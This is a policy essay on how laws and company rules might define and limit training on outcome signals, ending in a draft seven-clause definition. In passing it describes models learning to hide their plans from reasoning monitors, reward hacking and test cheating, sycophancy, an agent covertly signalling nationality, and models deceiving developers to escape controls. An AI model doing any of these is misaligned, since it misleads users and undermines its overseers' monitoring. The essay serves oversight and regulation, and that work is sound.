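Training a model on test results or users' clicks does not appear to break any frontier AI law. As of late 2026, the laws in force in the United States and the European Union require developers to produce documents, risk assessments and incident reports, but let them choose the rewards used in training. Their drafters still had to decide which activities count as training, mostly because a developer's duties depend on how much computing its training used.

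### Limits on rewards in late 2026

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules up to June 2026 for the most powerful models. They include six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. Four duties recur across them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. A limit on rewards would depart from this pattern. CSIS also found that the state bills with the heaviest requirements failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

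These laws could still affect rewards indirectly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer decides most of the framework's content, but if it includes a limit on rewards, breaking that limit breaks the law. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under its final wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer first fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A company can avoid most of this liability by announcing its limit in a blog post instead of in the framework. It can also change the framework if it publishes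 the change and a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI's internal rules go further than these laws, but they mostly concern containment. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release. OpenAI also thinks developers should now train frontier models without live internet access. A model trained this way can't email a real supplier and learn from the reply, but OpenAI can still reward it for passing sandboxed tests or train it on logs of users' reactions.

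OpenAI's latest proposal does not mention rewards either. On 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Reward training produces many of its gains through such reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise on the AIME competition, so perplexity would be a poor way to detect reward training. Outsiders also can't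 verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them with internal code.

One company policy restricts rewards directly. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and that OpenAI expects them to change.

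### What the European Commission counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which operations count. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

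The annex defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To judge systemic risk, the Commission uses a cumulative figure, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The two definitions differ in much the same way as the narrow and broad definitions of outcome-based training, and the Commission uses the broader one where it sees more danger.

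The cumulative figure explicitly covers filtered data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one. If generating a sample takes 1 unit and training on it takes 3, then generating the 100 takes 100 units and training on the 10 takes 30. The cumulative figure would be 130 units, compared with 30 under the figure for ordinary models.

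The count is the same whether the developer picked the 10 samples by running tests, by asking engineers or by length, so it can't show whether outcome signals shaped the model. It does depend on how many samples the developer generated and how many it kept, which an inspector would need to know to work out the selection pressure. But the Commission also accepts an estimate based on chip hours if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, so a company can comply without recording either number.

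The annex does not mention reinforcement learning. Reward updates count under both definitions because they change the weights, and the sampled answers presumably count towards the cumulative figure. The computing used to train a reward model or a teacher for distillation does not count, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. These exclusions are harmless in a rule about compute, but copying them into a limit on outcome signals would leave two large gaps. A company could train a reward model on data about which of its assistant's programs worked, or train a teacher on profits and pass what it learned to a student model through distillation.

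Another exclusion separates training from evaluation. Developers need not count compute used for "purely diagnostic processes that do not contribute to enhancing model capabilities", and the Commission's examples are model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This wording fits held-out evaluation well. But a company that tests 20 checkpoints and sells the best one has used the tests to get a more capable model, so the process was not purely diagnostic. The company could reply that the Commission lists model evaluations without any such condition. The distinction matters little in a compute count, because tests usually use far less compute than training. In a limit on outcome signals, it would determine whether whole categories of selection are covered.

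Ordinary research was a problem for the Commission's broad definition, so the Commission excludes computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training technique. The exclusion covers the experiments of a researcher who tries 50 settings, notes which works best and trains the product from scratch. It doesn't apply if she sells the best of the 50 models, because the result then reaches the product through the weights. An inspector could check whether any weights or data passed from the experiment to the product.

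This line has two weaknesses. A lesson can be as specific as "use setting 37", and a company can learn hundreds of such lessons from one profitable benchmark. And if a program runs the experiments and picks the setting, no human has learnt anything, so the exclusion no longer fits.

The guidelines also count a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through any later development by the same provider, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A limit on outcome signals needs the same rule. Otherwise, a company could select the best checkpoint every month for a year and treat each one as a new model that had undergone only one small selection.

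### The lists in California and New York

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain and another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold. The list names two familiar methods, then adds a general phrase to cover new ones. Fine-tuning on filtered transcripts clearly counts, but choosing among checkpoints probably doesn't, because it doesn't modify the model.

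The final RAISE Act uses the same words. Neither law specifies how to treat discarded samples, so the Commission's guidelines are more precise on the activities that matter most here.

| Activity | European Commission, cumulative count | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private samples and discarding most | Counts | Not mentioned |
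| Training a reward model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Running evaluations | Does not count if purely diagnostic | Not mentioned |

New York originally went further on distillation. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The governor signed this version in December 2025 with changes already negotiated, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed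 the distillation clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text does not define distillation.

The lost definition would have been little help for a limit on outcome signals anyway. It was meant to catch cheap copies of large models, so it required the teacher to be larger than the student. It would not have covered a company that fine-tunes its assistant every night on the assistant's own winning programs, because there the teacher and student are the same size. The definition also required the student to end up with similar capabilities, which nobody can establish until training is over. The cost threshold counted only the final training run, so a developer could have left out what it spent generating and discarding samples.

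Both states use a purpose test to separate testing from release. A developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This wording groups developing with evaluating, so it offers no way to tell training from evaluation. OpenAI also trains and tests models together in its research stage. In *Pacing our model development*, the company asks California to require monitoring for serious incidents during both training and evaluation.

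A purpose test would also be easy to stretch. When a company sends a candidate model to 1% of its users for an A/B test, it is both evaluating the model and serving customers, and which purpose looks primary will depend largely on the company's own account. Even an honestly stated purpose can mislead, because what the developer did with the result matters more than why it ran the test. An engineer can run a test suite to check for faults, notice that one checkpoint scored much higher than the rest, and ship it.

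Both laws also contain a more useful carve-out. Developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". They can therefore test for deception without reporting each case they provoke. A limit on outcome signals would need similar protection for red-teaming, or developers might avoid looking for bad behaviour in case finding it restricted what they could do next.

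From 2027 California will also review its definitions every year. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law covers it, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria apply to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but they would be hard for any definition of outcome-based training to meet. A developer knows before training whether it plans to reward profit, but it may not know whether it will choose checkpoints by test results six months later. Verification is harder still, because outsiders can't see why a researcher dropped half of a dataset, whereas an accountant can check a company's revenue.

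### Defining a feed by the information it uses

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, already defines those feeds by the information they use. The New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* describes such a feed as one where posts from other users are "recommended, selected, or prioritized" based "in whole or in part" on information tied to the user or their device, with eight exemptions. The definition takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues the necessary rules. Much of the information it covers, such as which videos a teenager watched to the end, is effectively an outcome signal.

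The definition does not mention any algorithm. It covers both a neural network that ranks videos and a hand-written rule that puts the most-watched creator first, so an operator can't avoid the rule by changing its software. Nobody has to prove that a feed is addictive, either. A limit on training could similarly apply whenever information about results affected the choice of data, weights or outputs, whatever the method is called and whether or not the model learned anything bad. The three verbs would suit such a limit because they cover choosing one candidate as well as moving it up the order.

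The phrase "in whole or in part" means that a feed is covered even if it is 99% chronological and only 1% personalized. Applied to training, the phrase would have covered the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o however little weight OpenAI gave it, and nobody outside the company would have needed to know the weight. The drawback is that even a trace of outcome information would trigger the rule, so the exemptions would have to exclude many cases.

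New York's exemptions mostly describe permitted information as well. An operator may use privacy settings, show posts from accounts the user subscribes to, and answer a specific search. Two of the exemptions carry a condition. For example, an operator may show posts from subscribed accounts only if it does not also rank them on other information that the definition doesn't permit. Using permitted information therefore doesn't excuse using forbidden information. A similar condition for AI training would address the worry about fault correction in the previous section. A developer could use complaints to correct flattery, but would lose the exemption if it also chose among the corrected models by how often users came back.

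The last exemption covers whatever the operator must do to comply with the law itself. A limit on training would need a similar exemption, because a developer required to test for dangerous behaviour must be able to act on the results.

California's definition, in Counsel Stack's copy, also sets a broad rule about information followed by conditions that lift it. Another article of New York's business law adopts the state's definition by cross-reference and adds autoplay and infinite scroll to form a wider category of "addictive features" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520*). A definition based on one kind of information misses other ways of producing the same harm, and the wider category is one way to address that.

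The analogy between feeds and models weakens because a model's weights carry traces of everything its developer used to train it, including text written by earlier models that learned from results. An app ranks its feed afresh each time somebody opens it, so an inspector can list the inputs to that ranking. A feed ranked by total views across all users probably falls outside New York's definition, because the totals aren't associated with any one user, although the ranking still favours whatever holds attention. Training on public text that survived because it worked raises the same problem.

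### Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use monitors, often other models, to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write what the grader likes and hide its real plans. OpenAI therefore tries to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning during reward training. This gives the public a rare chance to see how well a developer follows a limit on its own rewards.

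OpenAI did not follow this rule perfectly. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it disclosed that it had accidentally graded some chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the independent AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, graders whose scores contributed to the reward had access to the reasoning of the models they were grading.

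Giving a grader access to the reasoning was enough to breach the limit, whether or not the grader paid attention to it or a model changed because of it. This makes the limit easy to check, since an inspector only needs to look at what the grader received. Whether the lapse did harm was a separate question, and OpenAI presented evidence that monitoring still worked. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis, after discussions with OpenAI staff that informed its review. This outside scrutiny is useful, but it came after OpenAI had chosen to disclose the problem, so it is little guide to lapses that a company doesn't notice or publish.

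OpenAI kept its policy after the incidents and said it was improving its internal processes to prevent more. The incidents suggest that a limit on outcome signals would be hard to enforce, because this was a simple rule about one piece of text and the company had its own reasons to obey it. Information about results can reach a model by many more routes, some of which increase revenue. A law would have to provide for accidental breaches and distinguish developers that report and repair them from those that conceal them.

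Because the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, they also don't cover a developer that fine-tunes a model on transcripts selected for honest-looking reasoning. That selection could indirectly put much the same pressure on the model's reasoning as a reward would.

A rule against grading reasoning would also conflict with process-based training. It would forbid the step-by-step grading that Lightman and colleagues used, wherever the written steps are the reasoning that monitors read. A developer that accepted both this rule and a ban on rewarding results would have little room for training, but could still reward a proposed action for looking sensible before anyone carries it out, as MONA's approval reward does. A drafter who wants both protections would have to separate the plan a model submits for approval from the reasoning that led to it, and allow graders to see the plan but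 not the reasoning.

### Reward Reports and other records

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, proposed that the builders of a learning system write down what they are optimising for, why they chose that objective and which effects they expect, and update the document as the system changes after release. The proposal builds on model cards, which are short documents that describe a finished model. Its worked examples include a film recommender, a traffic-control system and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

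The developers of the leading models do not appear to have adopted Reward Reports. They publish system cards, which concentrate on capabilities and test results. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, but the required contents are items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments, and do not include rewards. New York may be able to require reporting on rewards without a new statute, because the final RAISE Act lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A Reward Report for GPT-4o would have had to record the new thumbs-up signal and the effects OpenAI expected from it. That might not have prevented the sycophancy, but it would have given reviewers a reason to test for it.

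OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can later alter them, for instance in write-once storage, to help investigate incidents. For a limit on rewards, developers would also need to store what each grader received and what score it returned. Without the grader's input, a transcript can show that the assistant wrote a program but not whether the program had run before it was graded.

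### What a drafter can borrow

The Commission's counting rule would work best for a limit on outcome signals if the drafter changed the unit it counts. The rule counts operations, which measure effort, but a limit on outcome signals needs the number of candidates a developer generated, the number it kept and the measure it used to choose. Developers could supply this information for filtered transcripts, checkpoints and A/B tests.

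Lists help engineers know what to do day to day, but they become outdated. The Commission put its list in guidelines that it can revise, and warns that the list may change as technology evolves. California put its list in the statute and ended it with a general phrase. A limit on training would probably need a general rule in the law and a list of examples somewhere easier to amend.

Rules based on purpose are the hardest to apply to outcome-based training, because a developer can use the same test result both to evaluate a model and to improve it. A limit could instead use a presumption, as the AI Act does for large models. Once a model crosses the Act's compute threshold, the law presumes that it is highly capable, and a provider that disagrees must produce the evidence. A limit could similarly presume that a developer that changed or chose a model after seeing a test result used that result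 to do so. The developer could rebut this with a dated record showing that it made the decision before seeing the result, which would also give companies a reason to keep such records.

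## A draft definition tested on borderline cases

Some American proposals would pause or ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a ban would cover an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica, who is wary of new AI rules, doubts that anyone could say what the ban prohibits without a clear definition that regulators can enforce. A limit on outcome-based training also needs a clear, enforceable definition.

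The definition below is the author's own draft. It comes from no statute, bill or company policy, and no experiment has confirmed its numbers. It determines which practices a limit covers. The limit could ban those practices, cap them, or only require developers to report them.

### What counts as an outcome signal

> Clause 1. An outcome signal is a record of what happened after the developer's model acted, or a score that a program calculated or learned from such records. Sandbox tests, checks against a known answer and any reaction from users of a released model all count. A judgement does not count if the judge had not seen what the action led to.

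The last sentence of the draft definition exempts the approval reward that Farquhar and colleagues use in MONA. The overseer's estimate may be wrong, but the model can't raise it by changing what happens later. Without that sentence, a reviewer's opinion of a plan would count as an outcome signal, and developers would have no safer method to switch to.

The clause includes learned scores because a company could otherwise train a reward model on which of its assistant's past programs worked. It covers only scores given by a program, since an engineer's judgement always draws on what she has seen work. It includes all user reactions because a log of clicks doesn't show which users had already acted on the answer, and because such clicks probably helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

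Including sandboxed tests is the most burdensome choice, because it brings most reward training in programming under the definition. But the cheating in Countdown-Code and in MONA's coding task happened in such tests, so a definition without them would miss some of the best-measured cases. The argument for including answer checks in mathematics is weaker because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, matching the right answer is nearly the same as achieving the real goal, which leaves the model no loophole. Under a limit, developers could be required only to report training that uses these checks.

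The clause makes no exception for the result of a single step, so it covers even MONA's loan agent. An exception would be hard to word safely, because one-step training did not stop that agent from signalling nationality to a frozen decision-maker. A limit meant to encourage MONA should describe the method and permit it.

### What counts as using one

> Clause 2. A developer makes a covered use of an outcome signal when the signal determines, in whole or in part, a reward, the selection or weighting of training data, the choice among versions of a model, or when or how the developer retrains a model.

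If the clause covered only rewards, the coding assistant's company could still fine-tune on passing transcripts, which can move a model in the same direction as simple reward training. Extending the clause to data would still not cover choosing a release by A/B test.

The definition's wording on retraining covers a less obvious case. Suppose a company retrains its assistant whenever daily return visits fall, changes something each time, and stops when they recover. No reward or filter uses the number of return visits, but the company keeps retraining until it has a version that people return to.

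The phrase "in whole or in part" comes from New York's law on addictive feeds. It covers a hybrid search engine described in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). The engine evaluates results by an explicit process, such as asking whether the writer is an expert, but a very small neural network, which the developer fits to users' scores, sets the weight of each consideration. Ought regards this as a reasonable compromise. The phrase covers even a small network because developers could dispute any threshold for "small", and a limit can treat minor uses leniently.

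The clause applies to Lorica's agent if it selects experiments by how well a model did at some task, but not if it selects them by how well a model predicts existing text.

The clause does not cover every filter, and some filters make models safer. *Beyond Correctness* reports that developers have reduced reward hacking by filtering pairs of answers according to the gap between their two scores. If those scores come from paid raters who only read the answers, they are not outcome signals. Developers may also use complaints to identify and describe a fault, as long as they retrain the model on new transcripts scored against that description and not by users' reactions.

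### Models and data that descend from a covered use

> Clause 3. Coverage passes to any model built from the weights of a covered model. It also passes, for two generations, to models trained on a covered model's outputs or on data that a covered use selected. Coverage does not pass through text that a developer gathers from the public web.

Without this clause, a company could train a teacher model on trading profits, train a student on the teacher's outputs, delete the teacher, and truthfully say that it never showed the student a profit figure. If the clause covered a model's descendants without limit, it would eventually cover every model, because the web contains more and more text from models that learned from results.

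The evidence is against basing the limit on the share of inherited data, though that looks simpler. Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, fine-tuned three small models on each set, and then gave them ordinary reward training. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time with every set, and the share affected only how fast it got there. With the 5% set, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45% to 52% for the larger shares. For some bigger models, 1.2% had been enough. So a rule that ignored inherited data below 5% of the total would permit amounts that did harm in these tests. The comparison is rough because the tests measured the share of cheating examples and most inherited data would be honest, but a developer seldom knows what fraction is not.

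The two-generation limit is a guess. Researchers could replace it with a measurement by adapting the subliminal-learning test in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). That study compares each student with a control student trained identically, but on answers from a model not prompted to have the trait. Here, the teacher would be a model that had learned a detectable cheat from outcome signals, and each student would teach the next. The limit would be set at the generation where the student cheats no more than its control.

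Whether the clause applies depends on how the developer made the data, whatever the data looks like. A commenter on *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* similarly suggested that developers treat everything a model wrote under a prompt encouraging bad behaviour as contaminated by that prompt, even after filtering, at least for models of the same family. The clause should not ban all prompt changes between generating data and training on it. Azarbal also describes the opposite procedure, in which the developer generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them with a more tolerant prompt.

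### Search while the model is in use

> Clause 4. Search while a model is in use is not training, provided the developer keeps none of the outputs, scores or notes from it for training or later prompts.

Best-of-16 sampling greatly changes the outputs customers receive. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, ignoring ties, the scorer prefers the best of n outputs to an ordinary output with probability n/(n+1), which is 94% for n = 16. But the weights stay the same, so the next request starts from the same model. Without the exemption, an assistant that checked its own arithmetic before replying would count as being trained.

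The condition stops the company from fine-tuning each night on the day's winning programs. It also applies to the losers, because a developer can train a model to prefer the winner of each search to the loser. By a second result in the same paper, a model that reproduced best-of-n exactly would have to increase its preference for the best output over the worst, measured in log-probability, by an average of

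(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) nats.

For n = 16 this is about 50 nats, or 72 bits, so a stored pair contains a lot of information about what the scorer rates highly.

Run-time search still needs its own rule, because a larger search against a flawed scorer can make the results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* adds that when the scorer was trained on little data, a few samples might produce a misleading early gain. A company that tests its assistant with best-of-4 therefore learns little about best-of-64. The rule should require developers to test the whole product with the number of samples they intend to use, and to judge the results with something other than the scorer that picked them.

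### Tests that measure or veto

> Clause 5. A test is exempt if the developer only reports the result. It is also exempt if the developer wrote down a pass mark beforehand and does nothing with a failing model except withhold it, withdraw it, or restore the last released version.

Without this clause, a safety test that stopped a dangerous release would be a covered use, so developers would have a reason to run fewer such tests. They would also lose a source of information. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that how well a developer can measure alignment after training depends on which signals it left out.

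The developer has to set the pass mark before seeing the scores, because afterwards it could always find a mark that only its favourite passes. Restoring the last release is exempt because a company whose product is harming people should not have to check its ranking allowance first. This exemption would have let OpenAI replace the sycophantic HH version with GG at once. If OpenAI had instead compared several older versions by score, that would have counted as ranking.

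### Ranking within limits

> Clause 6. A developer may rank up to 20 candidates by an outcome signal, twice a year for each line of models. Every version, dataset or training recipe that the developer scored counts as a candidate. This allowance does not cover ranking by how often users return or how long they stay.

A ban on ranking would interfere with ordinary engineering. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained agents to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, a standard task in security testing. It tested four reward designs, training with each for 1,000 steps, evaluating every 100 steps on 100 held-out runs, and keeping each design's best checkpoint. These checkpoints succeeded in 87% to 90% of held-out runs. By step 1,000, held-out success had fallen to between 75% and 87%, although success on the training scenarios stayed high. A developer forbidden to compare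 checkpoints would have had a worse agent.

That project scored 40 candidates, twice the allowance, but it would have stayed within the limit if the researchers had tested every 200 steps. They would have lost little by testing less often, because the gaps between the four winners could be luck. With 100 runs and a true success rate of 88%, a score is typically off by about 3 points.

The definition caps the number of candidates because selection from a large enough pool can replace reward training, as Gan and Isola showed with 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model. Voting among the copies is slow, but a single copy did reasonably well on some tasks. They also showed, in a proof of concept, that distillation can reduce the computation that voting requires. A company could then get one fast model without training any model on a reward. The definition also caps the number of rounds because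 each round can start from the previous round's winner.

These numbers are generous. Two rankings of 20 supply up to 8.6 bits of selection, so a habit found in one candidate in 10,000 could appear in one chosen model in 25. No reasonable cap would have caught HH, which was one of only a handful of finalists, so the definition includes the exclusion for retention.

Comparing whole filters or datasets counts as ranking, so the allowance covers it, but scoring individual training examples by results counts as data selection, which has no allowance.

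### Records

> Clause 7. For each result, the developer records who saw it, when, and what they decided next. If the developer changed or chose a model after seeing a result and has no such record, an inspector may presume that the developer based the decision on the result.

Several of the other clauses depend on facts that only a record can establish. For example, vetoing models against a pass mark and ranking them can leave identical models, and the only difference may be when the pass mark was set. Record-keeping should be manageable, because test dashboards can log who opened them and the developer would have to write down only the decisions.

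### Twelve cases

The entries show whether each definition covers the practice.

| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word pretraining | No | No | No, because the model takes no action |
| Pretraining filter tuned on benchmarks | No | Yes, if the benchmark scores a model's actions | Yes, on the same condition, if the developer compares more than 20 filters |
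| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unit-test rewards | Depends on whether sandboxed tests count | Yes | Yes |
| Early stopping on validation loss | No | No | No, because the loss measures prediction |
| Best of 20 checkpoints by test results | No | Yes | No, up to twice a year |
| Safety test that blocks a release | No | Yes, on a strict reading | No, if the pass mark came first |
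| A/B test on retention | No | Yes | Yes, however few the versions |
| Rollback after an incident | No | Yes | No, if the company restores the last release |
| Best-of-16 with a verifier | No | Only if "the model" means the whole product | No, but the run-time rule applies |
| Fine-tuning on served search outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Purchased distilled model | No | Yes, if results shaped the teacher | Yes, on the same condition, for two generations |

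Of the twelve borderline cases, the narrow definition covers at most one, the draft up to six and the broad definition up to ten. The draft differs from the broad definition mainly in that it leaves developers free to test, refuse a release or undo one.

Supporters of the narrow definition could fairly object that, in the third row, the draft treats one round of fine-tuning on filtered data like months of reward training. At a 50% pass rate, one round can make a bad habit at most twice as common. The draft is probably too strict here, and a limit could require only a report for a single light round. Repeated rounds are different because the effect accumulates.

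Whether the definition covers early stopping depends on the measure used to decide when to stop. If training stops when the model's predictions of unseen text get worse, the decision involves no action and no outcome signal, so the definition doesn't cover it. Stopping when an agent's success rate peaks, as the security project did, is covered because it is a form of ranking.

The definition is hardest to apply to a purchased model. The buyer may know nothing about how the seller trained the teacher and can't tell from the finished weights.

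### Many small vetoes

Suppose the coding assistant's company sets a pass mark on its test suite every week for 30 weeks. Each week a new version has an 80% chance of passing. If it fails, the company goes back to the previous week's version and trains another. Clause 5 exempts all of these decisions because each is a veto with a mark fixed in advance.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that retrying until an output passes shifts a model by as many bits as filtering does, and the same algebra applies to versions of a model. Here each week adds log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, and 30 weeks add about 9.7 bits. A trait that helps versions pass could become up to 800 times as common, even though the company would have trained only about 38 versions.

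A careful developer may work in much the same way. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan in which researchers repeatedly audit a model while building it. When an audit finds signs of misalignment, such as tampering with rewards, they look for the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again with what they have learned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans. A rule that counted every retry towards the limit would penalise them for auditing often.

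The revision treats the two kinds of test differently. Retries on a performance test use up the same allowance as ranking, and a year's cost in bits is

passes × log₂(attempts ÷ passes).

The draft then sets one allowance of 10 bits a year for ranking and retries together, and keeps the cap of 20 candidates per ranking. The 30 weekly vetoes would use nearly all of the allowance. Retries on a safety test don't count towards the allowance, but after any retry the model must also pass a test that the people who retrained it have not seen. A developer might relabel a performance test as a safety test, so the exemption should apply only to faults that a reviewer can recognise in a single transcript.

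### Outside contractors

The company could also send its 20 checkpoints to a consultancy, which runs the tests and replies "release number 7" without anyone at the company seeing a score. Or it could buy transcripts that a vendor has "curated for quality", where quality means that the code worked.

The first draft is vague about both. Under the revision, a use counts whether the developer, a contractor or a program makes it. The revision also requires suppliers of models and training data to state in writing whether outcome signals were used to select or train their product, and it treats the product as covered if they won't. This would make some cheap data harder to use, because small vendors often don't know where their data came from.

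Independent evaluators need different treatment, since a developer should be able to show them unfinished models. According to Lorica, Anthropic already gives researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. The revision lets outside evaluators report faults and whether a model passed, but giving the developer scores for several candidates counts as ranking. Who pays the evaluators also matters. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities received top grades. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

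### Researchers' memory

An engineer who has run 500 reward experiments can later design a new training recipe without consulting her old files. The recipe uses no weights or data from those experiments, but it reflects what she learned from them.

No rule can make her forget, and barring her from new projects would be absurd. One possible remedy comes from Ought, which imagined an AI system in which one component proposes changes with reasons and another rejects any change justified only by a better overall score. A company can similarly have the engineer write down why the new recipe should work, without citing results, and have a colleague who hasn't seen the results decide whether the reason is convincing. "Longer training on hard problems, because the model stops too early" might pass, but "use setting 37" would not.

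This works less well than the other two repairs. A clever engineer can find a plausible reason for setting 37. The rule would also block harmless improvements, because some good settings have no known explanation, though the developer could still use such a setting by counting it against the ranking allowance. Automated research agents get no exemption for memory, because their notes are files that an inspector can read.

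After these changes, four clauses have new wording:

- Clause 2 adds: "A use counts whether the developer, a contractor or a program makes it. Purchased models and data are covered unless the supplier states in writing that no outcome signal shaped them."
- Clause 5 adds: "Retries on a performance test count towards the allowance in Clause 6. After a retry on a safety test, the model must also pass a test that the people who retrained it have not seen."
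- Clause 6 now reads: "A developer may use up to 10 bits of selection a year for each line of models, with at most 20 candidates in any ranking." The rule on what counts as a candidate and the exclusion for retention stay as they were.
- Clause 7 adds: "A researcher may apply lessons from earlier results if a reviewer who has not seen those results accepts a written reason that does not cite them."

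### The regulator's version and the company's own policy

A company can adopt the whole draft as an internal policy right away. It can interview its own staff, trust a reviewer's judgement about what counts as a fault, and change the allowance when it turns out to be wrong. It can also be stricter than any law, for example by forbidding all rewards based on user reactions while allowing unit tests.

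A regulator should cover fewer developers, and Anthropic's draft federal bill offers one model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Such a rule would not cover the small vendors that sell training data, so the large buyer should have the duty to find out where the data came from.

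The law should also contain fewer numbers. The 10 bits and the two generations are guesses, and Congress would be slow to correct them. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill to ban superintelligence that would let an official define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold over time. That is too much discretion over a whole definition, because a hostile or friendly official could rewrite the law, but it suits an allowance whose purpose the statute already fixes.

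Alternatively, each company could propose its own figure. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require developers to specify and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An outcome signal is arguably such an input. A company would then set its allowance under Clause 6, and the government would hold it to that figure. Companies would probably propose high figures, so CAISI would need the power to reject them.

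A regulator should begin by requiring companies to report most covered uses. Banning every covered use would stop unit-test rewards, which all the leading developers rely on, and no evidence yet supports going that far. Rewards and release choices based on retention are a better candidate for an early ban, because products can do without them and the potential harm falls on users. Companies should never need prior approval for an emergency rollback and can notify the regulator afterwards.

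Verification differs most, because a company can ask its engineers what they did, while a regulator needs the presumption in Clause 7 and somebody who can read the logs. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. An annual audit suits a company with a few releases a year, but if a company retrains every five hours, as Cursor has done, the auditor would have to sample the logs continuously or rely on evaluators inside the company, whom the SAFE AI Act would provide.

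Most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for about 2,600 five-hour training cycles. Until then, the only limits on outcome signals will be those companies set for themselves. A company that expects a law should start keeping the records in Clause 7 now, because nobody can reconstruct later who had seen which result.
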